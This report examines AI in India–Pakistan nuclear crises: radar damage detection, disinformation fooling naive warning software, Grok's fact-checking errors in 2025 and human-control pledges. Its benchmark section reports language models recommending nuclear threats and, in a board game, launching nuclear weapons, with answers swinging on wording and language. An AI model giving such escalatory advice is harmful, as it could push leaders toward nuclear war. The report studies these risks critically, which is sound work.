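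Other methods use satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) introduced a simple method that takes the change in each pixel's average radar echo after an attack and divides it by the amount the echo normally varies. A large result suggests damage. In tests on more than half a million labelled buildings in 12 cities, the method had an AUC of 0.88 in Ukraine and 0.81 in Gaza. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen damaged building above a randomly chosen intact one, so guessing would score 0.5.

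Here too, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. At one plausible setting, a method with a score of 0.88 would flag 80% of damaged buildings and 20% of intact ones. In a district of 1,000 buildings, half of them damaged, it would flag 500 buildings, 400 of them correctly. If a few missiles had damaged only 10 of the 1,000, it would flag 206, 8 of them correctly. The software is therefore better suited to widespread destruction, as in Mariupol or Gaza, than to the limited strikes of 2019 and 2025.

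A newer radar method measures how closely the returning waves match between passes, since rubble scatters them differently from an intact wall. AlphaGalileo's *Using public satellite imagery* reports that the method correctly reconstructed where and when destruction happened in Beirut, Mariupol and Gaza. It needs only one image after the event, but The Debrief's *New AI Tool Uses Free Satellite Data to Reveal Warzone Destruction* explains that it gives a new assessment every 12 days. The fighting in May 2025 lasted 88 hours, so a satellite that passes once every 12 days would have had about a 31% chance of passing during it. Governments can use more satellites, but people still do much of the work of assessing war damage by hand, according to *Near-real time fires detection using satellite imagery in Sudan conflict* (2025).

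None of this would have settled the argument over Balakot, where even sharp optical images could barely show the disputed holes. Pixels in free radar images are about 10 metres wide, so the hostel that India said it had hit would cover little more than one pixel. Training could even make the software worse at finding such damage. If the people labelling the training images saw an intact roof on a building wrecked inside, they would have marked it undamaged, and the software would have learned to do the same.

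Software that detects change can't identify its cause. If it had compared an image of Nur Khan from before India's strike with one taken after Pakistan's own demolition work there, it would have reported heavy damage, and a careless user would have attributed all of it to the strike.

Doctored images are a more serious problem. If someone adds a crater to a picture or paints one out, the program will compare the altered pixels the same way it compares real ones. At the briefing on 10 May, India showed pictures of intact runways at Sirsa and Suratgarh and pointed out their time stamps. The pictures may well have been genuine, but anyone with editing software can change a time stamp. A better check is to get the image directly from the satellite's operator and compare it with one from another company.

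### The night of 10 May as a thought experiment

Damage software uses one kind of evidence, but a leader in a crisis needs a judgment based on many kinds. The following example shows how a program might combine them. The program, its starting estimate and all the likelihood ratios are invented, and the four signals are loosely based on events around 10 May 2025.

Imagine a program in New Delhi that estimates whether Pakistan is preparing to use nuclear weapons. It starts at 1 in 1,000.

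- **Radar track:** a fast missile flies from Pakistan towards an Indian air base, and the software cannot rule out a nuclear-capable type. Likelihood ratio 5.
- **Explosion video:** a clip of a blast spreads online with a caption claiming that a Pakistani nuclear site is on fire, which might push Pakistan to use its weapons before it loses them. Likelihood ratio 4.
- **Broadcast claim:** a television channel reports the fire at the nuclear site. Likelihood ratio 4.
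- **Command authority notice:** news agencies report that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Likelihood ratio 10.

The first version of the program treats the signals as independent and multiplies all four ratios. The second version also records where each signal came from and what prompted it.

| Signal | Estimate if the signals are independent | Estimate if the program tracks origins |
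| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Radar track | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Explosion video | 2% | 0.5% |
| Broadcast claim | 7% | 0.5% |
| Command authority notice | 44% | 1% |

The second version counts the radar track at full value but gives the video a ratio of 1. India has just bombed several Pakistani bases, so videos of explosions would be circulating whatever Pakistan was doing with its nuclear weapons, and nobody has confirmed where this one was filmed. The television channel based its report on the video, so the report also gets a ratio of 1. The notice's ratio falls from 10 to 2, because a government might call such a meeting after attacks on its air bases even if it had no plan to use nuclear weapons.

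An official who saw the 44% figure might advise India to disperse its nuclear forces as a precaution. Pakistan could detect the dispersal, and a similar program in Rawalpindi might count it as new and independent evidence that India was preparing to strike. Each program would then be reacting to the other's output. By Mike Pompeo's account, Indian and Pakistani officials ended up in a similar position without any software in February 2019.

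The first version is also easy to manipulate. Five copies of the video, each with a ratio of 4, would raise its estimate from 0.1% to just over 50% with no other evidence. Coordinated accounts, like those that seem to have pushed the Kirana Hills rumour, could easily supply the copies. No known military decision in May 2025 depended on a false report, so a SIPRI paper covered in The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak n-clash* goes too far in arguing that AI-enabled disinformation could "easily" have led to a longer war and possibly a nuclear confrontation. But a program that counted posts as evidence would give false reports a direct route to decision-makers, which they seem to have lacked in that crisis.

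Experts cited in Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* call this kind of corruption "poisoning" and fear it could lead to a hasty nuclear launch. In its statement to the UN, Pakistan also warns that manipulated warning systems could start a conflict, and proposes banning the use of AI to manipulate data in nuclear command systems.

Tracking origins is harder than the table suggests. Software can match copies of a video or follow a link from one article to another, but it cannot trace a source that nobody has written down, such as the one behind Pakistan's missile warning of February 2019. It can also be misled by hacked accounts. The false announcement of damage at Karachi was posted from the port's hacked account, so software would have recorded it as coming from the port itself, which is normally the best source on the subject.

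The program can also make the opposite mistake and discard real evidence. If the television channel had sent its own reporter to the site, the program should give the channel's claim a ratio above 1. Restoring the full ratio of 4 would raise the final estimate from 1% to about 4%. That is still low, but a program that routinely merged separate reports could miss a real preparation for nuclear use.

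### What software could do better than people

Much of the checking in both crises, such as tracing old footage, was slow, repetitive work that software does well. A program can reduce each video frame to a short code and search an archive for matches in seconds. This might have traced the video said to show Nur Khan to Khartoum airport before many people saw it. The program would find no match for new footage, or for old footage missing from the archive.

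Software can also examine more sites. A few analysts cannot check every airfield in Pakistan after every satellite pass, and India plans to add 52 military satellites, according to Lalwani and colleagues. A program could sort the images and send people the few that show a change. It would make many mistakes where damage is rare, but checking 206 flagged buildings is less work than checking 1,000. Radar satellites would also help when there is cloud, as there was over Balakot in the first hours.

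Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that when nuclear-armed countries distrust each other, better reconnaissance can give their leaders more credible information. Another Chinese academic wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgment. This argument is strongest when the evidence exists but people are too slow to find it. It is weaker when sensors cannot measure what leaders want to know, such as what type of warhead an incoming missile carries.

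Speed would matter most when the warning is as short as the 30 to 45 seconds claimed for Nur Khan. Once the radar had a track, a program could identify the type of missile almost at once, leaving nearly all the remaining time to sound alarms and fire interceptors. Better information sharing could also prevent accidents like the downing of the Indian helicopter at Budgam. The Press Information Bureau says that Akashteer reduces the danger of friendly fire by giving everyone the same picture. This is plausible if the network transmits each aircraft's identity along with its position.

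A program also isn't affected by panic, fatigue or a desire for revenge, so it applies the same threshold on the fourth night of a war as in an exercise. But it will repeat the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, and every unit that runs it may make that mistake at once. Human crews are less consistent, so their errors are less likely to coincide.

Khan proposes that both militaries adopt "pause-and-verify" rules, under which automated air defences would need a second confirmation before they widened their list of targets during an ambiguous alert. By the arithmetic above, this would help only if the second source could not make the same error for the same reason as the first. An infrared sensor would therefore be a better check on a radar than another radar of the same model. A warning time of half a minute also leaves little room for a pause.

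Software could help more just after impact. Sensors for light, blast and radiation around a base such as Nur Khan could quickly establish that an explosion was conventional, and software could pass that on before rumours or broken communications led anyone to fear a nuclear attack. The likelihood ratio would be very large, because nuclear and conventional explosions differ in ways the sensors can measure.

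## Language models as fact-checkers and advisers in a crisis

Sensors can distinguish a conventional explosion from a nuclear one, but they cannot check a television report or a video clip. In May 2025, X users asked Grok, a chatbot that X had built into the site two months earlier, to check such claims. Such chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write their own answers. Researchers have also asked language models what a nuclear-armed government should do next, which is a harder task.

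### Asking Grok whether a post is true

A user who doubts a post replies to it, tags Grok and types something like "is this true?" Grok's answer appears publicly below the question. For *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes that year's fighting. Users asked Grok to verify something in about 18% of the requests, and 9.5% of the exchanges were about war.

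Grok's median reply time was under three minutes, but users typically asked it to verify a post about six hours after the post went up. The first Community Note that other users rated helpful, and that X therefore displayed, took a median of 21 hours. So Grok's answers typically came about 15 hours earlier, but few people benefited because the median answer had only 44 views, compared with two million for the post declaring Karachi port "in ashes".

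Some of Grok's answers about the fighting were badly wrong. It identified the old footage of Khartoum airport as a missile strike on Nur Khan, and said a burning building in Nepal was "likely" Pakistan's military response, according to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict*. BOOM found that Grok had mistaken a video-game dogfight for real combat, and wildfires in Chile for an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. When asked about the deepfake of Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Grok replied that there was "no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated".

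At least one of these errors was easy to avoid. BOOM used a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, to find that the Khartoum footage dated from March 2025 or earlier. But journalists reported these answers because they were wrong, and did not count how often Grok was right. The examples therefore show the kinds of mistake Grok made but are poor evidence of how common they were.

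### A near-tie with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such mistakes are. They counted 1,555,275 English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity, a rival chatbot, to check posts on X between February and September 2025. They also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren (2026), citing the latest version of the study in *Fact-check? True!*, report that the model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

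It would be a mistake to conclude that Grok was nearly as accurate as a professional. Both figures measure agreement, and the professionals did not agree very often. A simple model gives a sense of what the numbers could mean. Suppose that every verdict is either true or false, and that each fact-checker is right with probability p, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

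p² + (1 − p)² = 0.593

which gives p ≈ 0.72. To agree with such fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, Grok would have to be right about 68% of the time. Real verdicts are messier than this. Two fact-checkers may disagree only about whether a post is false or merely misleading, and Grok may share some of their mistakes, so neither 72% nor 68% is a measurement. But the model shows that a near-tie is quite compatible with Grok being wrong on almost a third of the posts.

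The tie is also fragile, since an earlier version of the same study, *@Grok Is This True?*, found a statistically significant gap in a smaller sample.

| | Earlier version | September 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

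Most of the change came from the fact-checkers, whose agreement fell by almost five points. If each of the 188 posts counts as one comparison, the margin of error on Grok's figure is about seven points either way, so the true gap could easily be zero or several times the measured 1.4 points.

Wack and Warren's own, newer data come from a 10% sample of the requests that asked Grok to check a post in January and February 2026, 47,899 in all. The median reply time was 59 seconds. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. If that is roughly right, people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. A chatbot can tell them that a post is accurate, but Community Notes can't, because X does not display notes that confirm a post, however highly users rate them. Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in the sample, and none appeared. A confirming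 note would have been useful on the early reports of Indian aircraft losses in May 2025.

However, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link that readers could check, and nearly 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Wack and Warren used Perplexity, another chatbot, rather than professionals to check a sample of 600 verdicts. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because two chatbots that read the same web pages can make the same mistake.

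The sample includes 4,530 posts about war and geopolitics, but it ends on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). The data therefore barely cover the kind of week when a chatbot's errors would matter most.

### Why breaking news is harder

To check a settled claim, a chatbot only has to find a published answer, but in the first hours of a battle there may be none. Since February 2026, Full Fact has tested chatbots in this situation by putting claims to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before it publishes its own checks. It recorded multiple errors, including some models misidentifying pictures and footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel. By contrast, ASL19 describes accurate Grok answers from the Iran war that cited professional fact-checkers, who had evidently already checked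 the claims.

Grok also draws on live discussion on X, as Bobek and colleagues note, so it may rely on the same posts that a user is asking about. On the night of 8 May 2025, a search of X for news from Karachi would have turned up many reports of an attack on the port. Looking for an official source would not always have helped, because the port's own account was hacked. Unlike a reporter, who could telephone the harbour, a chatbot depends on what other people have written.

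Answers can also change as the news does. A month after the India–Pakistan fighting, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok had given inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. The news site Indicator says Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or pictures of conflict. That warning applies to officials in a crisis, who usually have to judge a single report.

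Language models check facts better when good sources exist. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a program that searches the web, checks whether it has enough evidence and then writes a Community Note. Over three months it published 1,614 notes, which users rated more helpful than notes written by people. The advantage was large for posts about health and pseudoscience, but small or absent for posts about AI-generated content, the category that includes the faked military spokesman. Users may also rate a note helpful even if it is wrong.

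Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* suggests giving models a database of evidence that people have already checked. This is sensible for old rumours, such as the hoax about cash machines closing. But someone has to check a new claim first, and chatbots may be reducing the number of people who do. Indicator reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which requests for Community Notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Other causes may have contributed, but if Grok drove volunteers away, it weakened one of the sources it could have used.

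### Asking models for nuclear advice

A model that drafts options for a prime minister would be much closer to the decision than a chatbot that misleads a user by misidentifying a video. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a model might recommend. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's place and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

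In an escalation scenario, the model advises one of the nine nuclear-armed states and recommends one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. In one example, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal. With the United States as the victim and China as the attacker, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat. Some in Pakistan feared something close to this scenario after India struck Nur Khan in May 2025, though India did nothing of the kind.

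The table gives the results for escalation. The two middle columns show how often each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The last two columns, which cover all nine countries, show how often the five answers to a question were identical and how often they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | Advising India | Advising Pakistan | Five identical answers | Nuclear and non-nuclear mixed |
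| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9% | 16.2% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.2% | 24.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.0% | 8.9% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9% | 17.4% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.3% | 34.6% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 22.0% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.6% | 13.6% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.2% | 22.2% | 37% | 27% |
| All models | 11.2% | 19.9% | 43% | 24% |

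Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's escalation answers, and Claude made none.

The 43% in the bottom row is less bad than it looks, because a model that gave its usual answer to a question 84% of the time would give five matching answers only about 43% of the time. The 24% is more worrying. For about a quarter of the questions, an official who asked once might have received a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, while a colleague who typed the same words received one for a conventional response or none. Neither would know unless they compared answers. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

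All eight models chose nuclear options more often for Pakistan than for India. Pakistan's average was the second highest of the nine countries, after North Korea's 31.1%, while India's was level with Israel's and above only the United States' 9.6%. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this a bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice to make such a threat may follow its doctrine. India's low figure would likewise fit its no-first-use pledge. The models did sometimes refer to such policies; in a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

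That explanation is plausible, but models learn from public text, and Pakistan's public statements are meant to sound threatening. If Yusuf and Zeb are right that most nuclear signalling in South Asia is noise, a model could have learned to treat Pakistan's bluffs as its plans. Indian officials who used such a model to predict Pakistan's next move would then overestimate the danger. The benchmark cannot distinguish this error from a sound understanding of doctrine. The contrast between the two countries also nearly disappears in the arms control scenarios, where models advised India to refuse cooperation in 74.2% of answers and Pakistan in 74.9%.

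The wording of the question also affected the answers, though less than the country did. One version added that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some advisers wanted a strategic nuclear strike. With this wording, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points, and those of GPT and GLM rose by about four. The other five models showed no significant change. In a real crisis, an alarmed official would probably include such statements in the question.

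### Simulated crises and prompts in Japanese

A single question can't show what happens when each side responds to the other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The superpowers were invented and loosely modelled on those of the Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed. India was in roughly this position after its accidental missile launch in 2022.

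No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Deadlines greatly changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game when there was no time limit, but with one it won 75% of its games and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem the safest of the three models.

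These results come from games that rewarded winning. Every game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. India and Pakistan stopped fighting in 2025 with both claiming success, an outcome the games did not produce. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate how often a rare event such as a nuclear attack would happen.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its decisions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board game in which only their side has nuclear weapons, launching them guarantees victory, and the other side cannot retaliate. Touchent ran each version 30 times each in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. With the two sides level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When it was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of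 the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

A further test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same game, which the model was already winning, and separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

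The language of reasoning accounted for most of the difference. In Japanese the model often wrote about moral cost and millions of lives, neither of which the prompt mentioned. But the instruction to reason in English raised launches from 40% to 93%, so the behaviour was unstable even within one language. Other languages did not always reduce launches. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but did so in 30% of the Portuguese runs. Touchent did not test Hindi or Urdu, and these results give no basis for predicting whether either would raise or lower the launch rate.

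### From the tests to a real crisis

None of the three studies asked models to do what a government adviser does. The benchmark left out private messages, conditional offers and requests for more information, which made up much of what officials did on 27 February 2019 and 10 May 2025. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 19% of answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Touchent's game ruled out retaliation, whereas India and Pakistan can each destroy the other's cities.

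The benchmark also has no human baseline, so nobody can tell whether 19.9% is high. Generals and diplomats given the same five options on Pakistan's behalf might threaten nuclear use more often than the models did, or almost never. Jensen and colleagues cite one earlier comparison, a 2024 study by Lamparth and others, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China war game. That game had no nuclear options, and the models are now very old. The GPT, Claude and Gemini versions in the 2026 studies are also out of date. The benchmark's results apply only to the versions it tested, and newer ones may be steadier or have different faults.

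No public evidence shows that India's or Pakistan's nuclear command uses language models. Both countries have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (the next section examines what that promise covers). Elsewhere, language models are already in military use. Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post report that Claude was central to the US campaign in Iran.

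If either country brought a language model into its crisis staff, it would probably use the model first to write summaries. The Indian army says it already used AI for this in May 2025. A summary written at 8 a.m. on 10 May would have had to mention the reported meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority. Whether the summary presented the meeting as a fact or as a press report could have mattered more than any recommendation at the end, but all three studies measured only the recommendations.

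## How people use machine advice, and what human control promises

An automated summary, whether accurate or misleading, affects decisions only if someone relies on it. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting output that is good enough to use. An officer who believed a false nuclear alarm from software would show automation bias, while one who fired at a helicopter that the software had correctly labelled friendly would show algorithm aversion.

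Automation bias can also lead to inaction, when people miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Better software doesn't solve this problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People might therefore find it hardest to doubt a warning program that had been right for ten years.

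### Cadets, students and aircraft pictures

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for both errors. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had some university education. The 702 came from a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

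Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice pictures, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change it. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

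The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the correct answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

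The figures in the last row are about twice those in the second because they leave out the rounds in which the advice was right. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. If the advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, then 229 of those roughly 258 rounds, or nearly 90%, count as aversion. In most of them, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

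The researchers conclude that the cadets were better calibrated than the public, meaning that their trust came closer to what an adviser deserved. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The public hardly responded to either description. But because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets responded sensibly to a label that was useless for the task. Officers can evidently use such a label within seconds, so an inaccurate one could mislead them as quickly.

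Training may explain the cadets' advantage, though the study can't establish that. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. Their practice score was 77%, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

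A bigger limit is that the task barely resembled a crisis. Participants had a time limit, but nobody would die if they were wrong, and they had not spent three nights under attack. Horowitz and Kahn describe research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose, so a nuclear crisis might produce less automation bias and more algorithm aversion. The experiment also did not test whether people miss a danger when the machine gives no warning, and its nine countries did not include India or Pakistan.

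### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

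The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more complicated account. Aegis detected the airliner's civilian transponder signal soon after take-off. An operator had also picked up a military signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and wrongly matched it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft sent both kinds of signal. As a check, he had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor did not find it, partly because of poor light, a change of time zone and the airliner's late departure. The captain then received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

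The crew also wrongly concluded that the climbing airliner was descending (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). After the battle, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its usual air corridor. The Navy's investigation later found that it had been climbing inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

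The Vincennes crew misread correct data and combined it with a signal from another aircraft, so they probably did not overrule a clear verdict of "civilian". The ship fired even though several trained people stood between the radar and the missile and one of them made an extra check. Unlike the missile crew that hit the helicopter at Budgam in 2019, the Vincennes crew had the information that would have identified its target.

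Early reports such as Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* blamed the sailors. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to this accident and to those of 2003, when American Patriot missile crews hit friendly aircraft in Iraq. The Pentagon's response gives his argument some support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, it planned to change the displays that showed critical information about approaching targets, and to introduce psychological tests for operators. Having a "human in the loop" is a weaker safeguard than the phrase suggests when that person has to rely on a confusing screen.

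### What the two governments have promised

According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, India and Pakistan have both made statements in favour of human control over nuclear use. The table combines entries from that page with the governments' own texts: India (2025), India (2026) and Pakistan's submission to the UN. Its sources for two speeches are Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*, with the date taken from Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025), and NDTV.

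| Date | Speaker | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Pakistan, endorsing the outcome of a summit in South Korea | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| 2025 | Pakistan, to the UN | "Meaningful human control" of decisions on nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports" |
| 24 September 2025 | Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif | AI applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited" |
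| 3 November 2025 | India, at the UN | "Decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" |
| 24 February 2026 | India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri | "The decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" |
| 15 June 2026 | India's ambassador Charanjeet Singh | Human judgement "throughout the AI lifecycle" in military uses generally |

The Arms Control Association quotes Misri differently, as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". India's published text is narrower, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it would not apply to an order to disperse warheads. Both versions could be accurate, because Misri may have departed from his text.

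In its submission, Pakistan supports a principle that other states had adopted, which is not quite a promise about its own weapons. The statement Pakistan endorsed in 2024 covers more, because "informing" a decision includes the warning and analysis that come before it. The association lists no such endorsement by India.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including any AI in them. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour and that India and Pakistan abstained. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how countries run those systems and disclose information about them. India said countries did not yet agree on what the concepts meant, and that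 AI could have "positive effects" on nuclear command.

*Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) attributes India's abstention to concern that the text neglected nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That may be part of the reason, but India did not mention it when explaining its vote.

### What happens before the decision

India could keep its promise of human control and still let software do every step before the decision. Programs could merge the radar tracks, estimate the chance of a nuclear attack, summarise the night's reports and list the options, and the prime minister would still decide. In the invented example of 10 May, two programs turned the same four signals into estimates of 44% and 1%. A prime minister who saw only one of those figures would fully control the decision but not the information used to make it.

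A promise that covers "informing" a decision closes only part of this gap. An officer who forwarded a program's summary without checking it might still count as the human in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should keep control, but differing views among states and experts. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no test for AI systems is comparable to measuring neutrons from a warhead, which inspectors can do.

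An opinion article in Military Times, *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard, because attention drifts and skills fade. Those problems are worse for a radar crew, which may confirm thousands of harmless tracks, than for a prime minister making his first nuclear decision, but the prime minister depends on what the crew reports.

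Pakistan has described the danger more fully than its pledge suggests. Its submission to the UN warned that commanders might rely too heavily on flawed recommendations. On 27 October 2025 (the published text misprints the year as 2024), Pakistan asked how an AI-driven command system would react to a high-speed missile, but it did not describe what its own officers would see on their screens.

### Thirty seconds, five minutes, an hour

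How much a person can correct depends largely on how much time they have. These suggestions are based on what went wrong in the two crises, and nobody has tested them together.

| Time | What a person can check | Useful safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | Whether another sensor already on the screen shows the same object | Source labels, stated uncertainty, a second sensor of a different type |
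| 5 minutes | Whether a base still answers, and whether an explosion there was conventional | Calls to one's own units, blast and radiation sensors |
| 1 hour | Where a video or claim came from, and what the other government says | A hotline call, an analyst who has not seen the program's estimate |

A radar on a mast would give roughly thirty seconds' warning of a low-flying BrahMos, which is too little time to investigate anything. Engineers and officers therefore have to decide years earlier what the screen will show. For a missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, it should show "warhead unknown". A percentage would be worse than no figure if it were based on an undisclosed guess about the base rate. Standing orders can also allow an alarm and the use of interceptors on such limited evidence but rule out a nuclear launch.

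Five minutes is enough time to make a phone call. Someone at Srinagar could have asked air traffic control about the helicopter, and someone could have called the Nur Khan base after the missiles hit it. An official with a language model could ask it the same question five times to see whether the answers agree, since the models in the nuclear benchmark often gave different answers. But hurried checks can mislead. On the Vincennes, officers searched for a scheduled flight, failed to find it, and became more confident in a mistake. Failing to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there if the searcher would probably have missed it anyway.

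With an hour, people can contact the source directly. An editor could have telephoned Karachi's port instead of trusting its hacked account. A hotline call may also need this much time, because reaching the right person may take far longer than five minutes. On 10 May 2025, according to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan had trouble connecting to the hotline, and its High Commission asked at 12:37 pm Indian time for a call between the two directors-general of military operations. The call began at 3:35 pm. The caller may also be lying, so a call helps most when it includes something the other side can verify, such as the number of missiles launched by mistake and where they are heading.

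Either government could adopt most of this alone. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Supporting Nuclear Fail-safe* recommends that nuclear-armed states review their protections against accidental or mistaken use, which requires no treaty or inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also calls for technical talks between such states on automated "firebreaks".

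### When too little analysis is the danger

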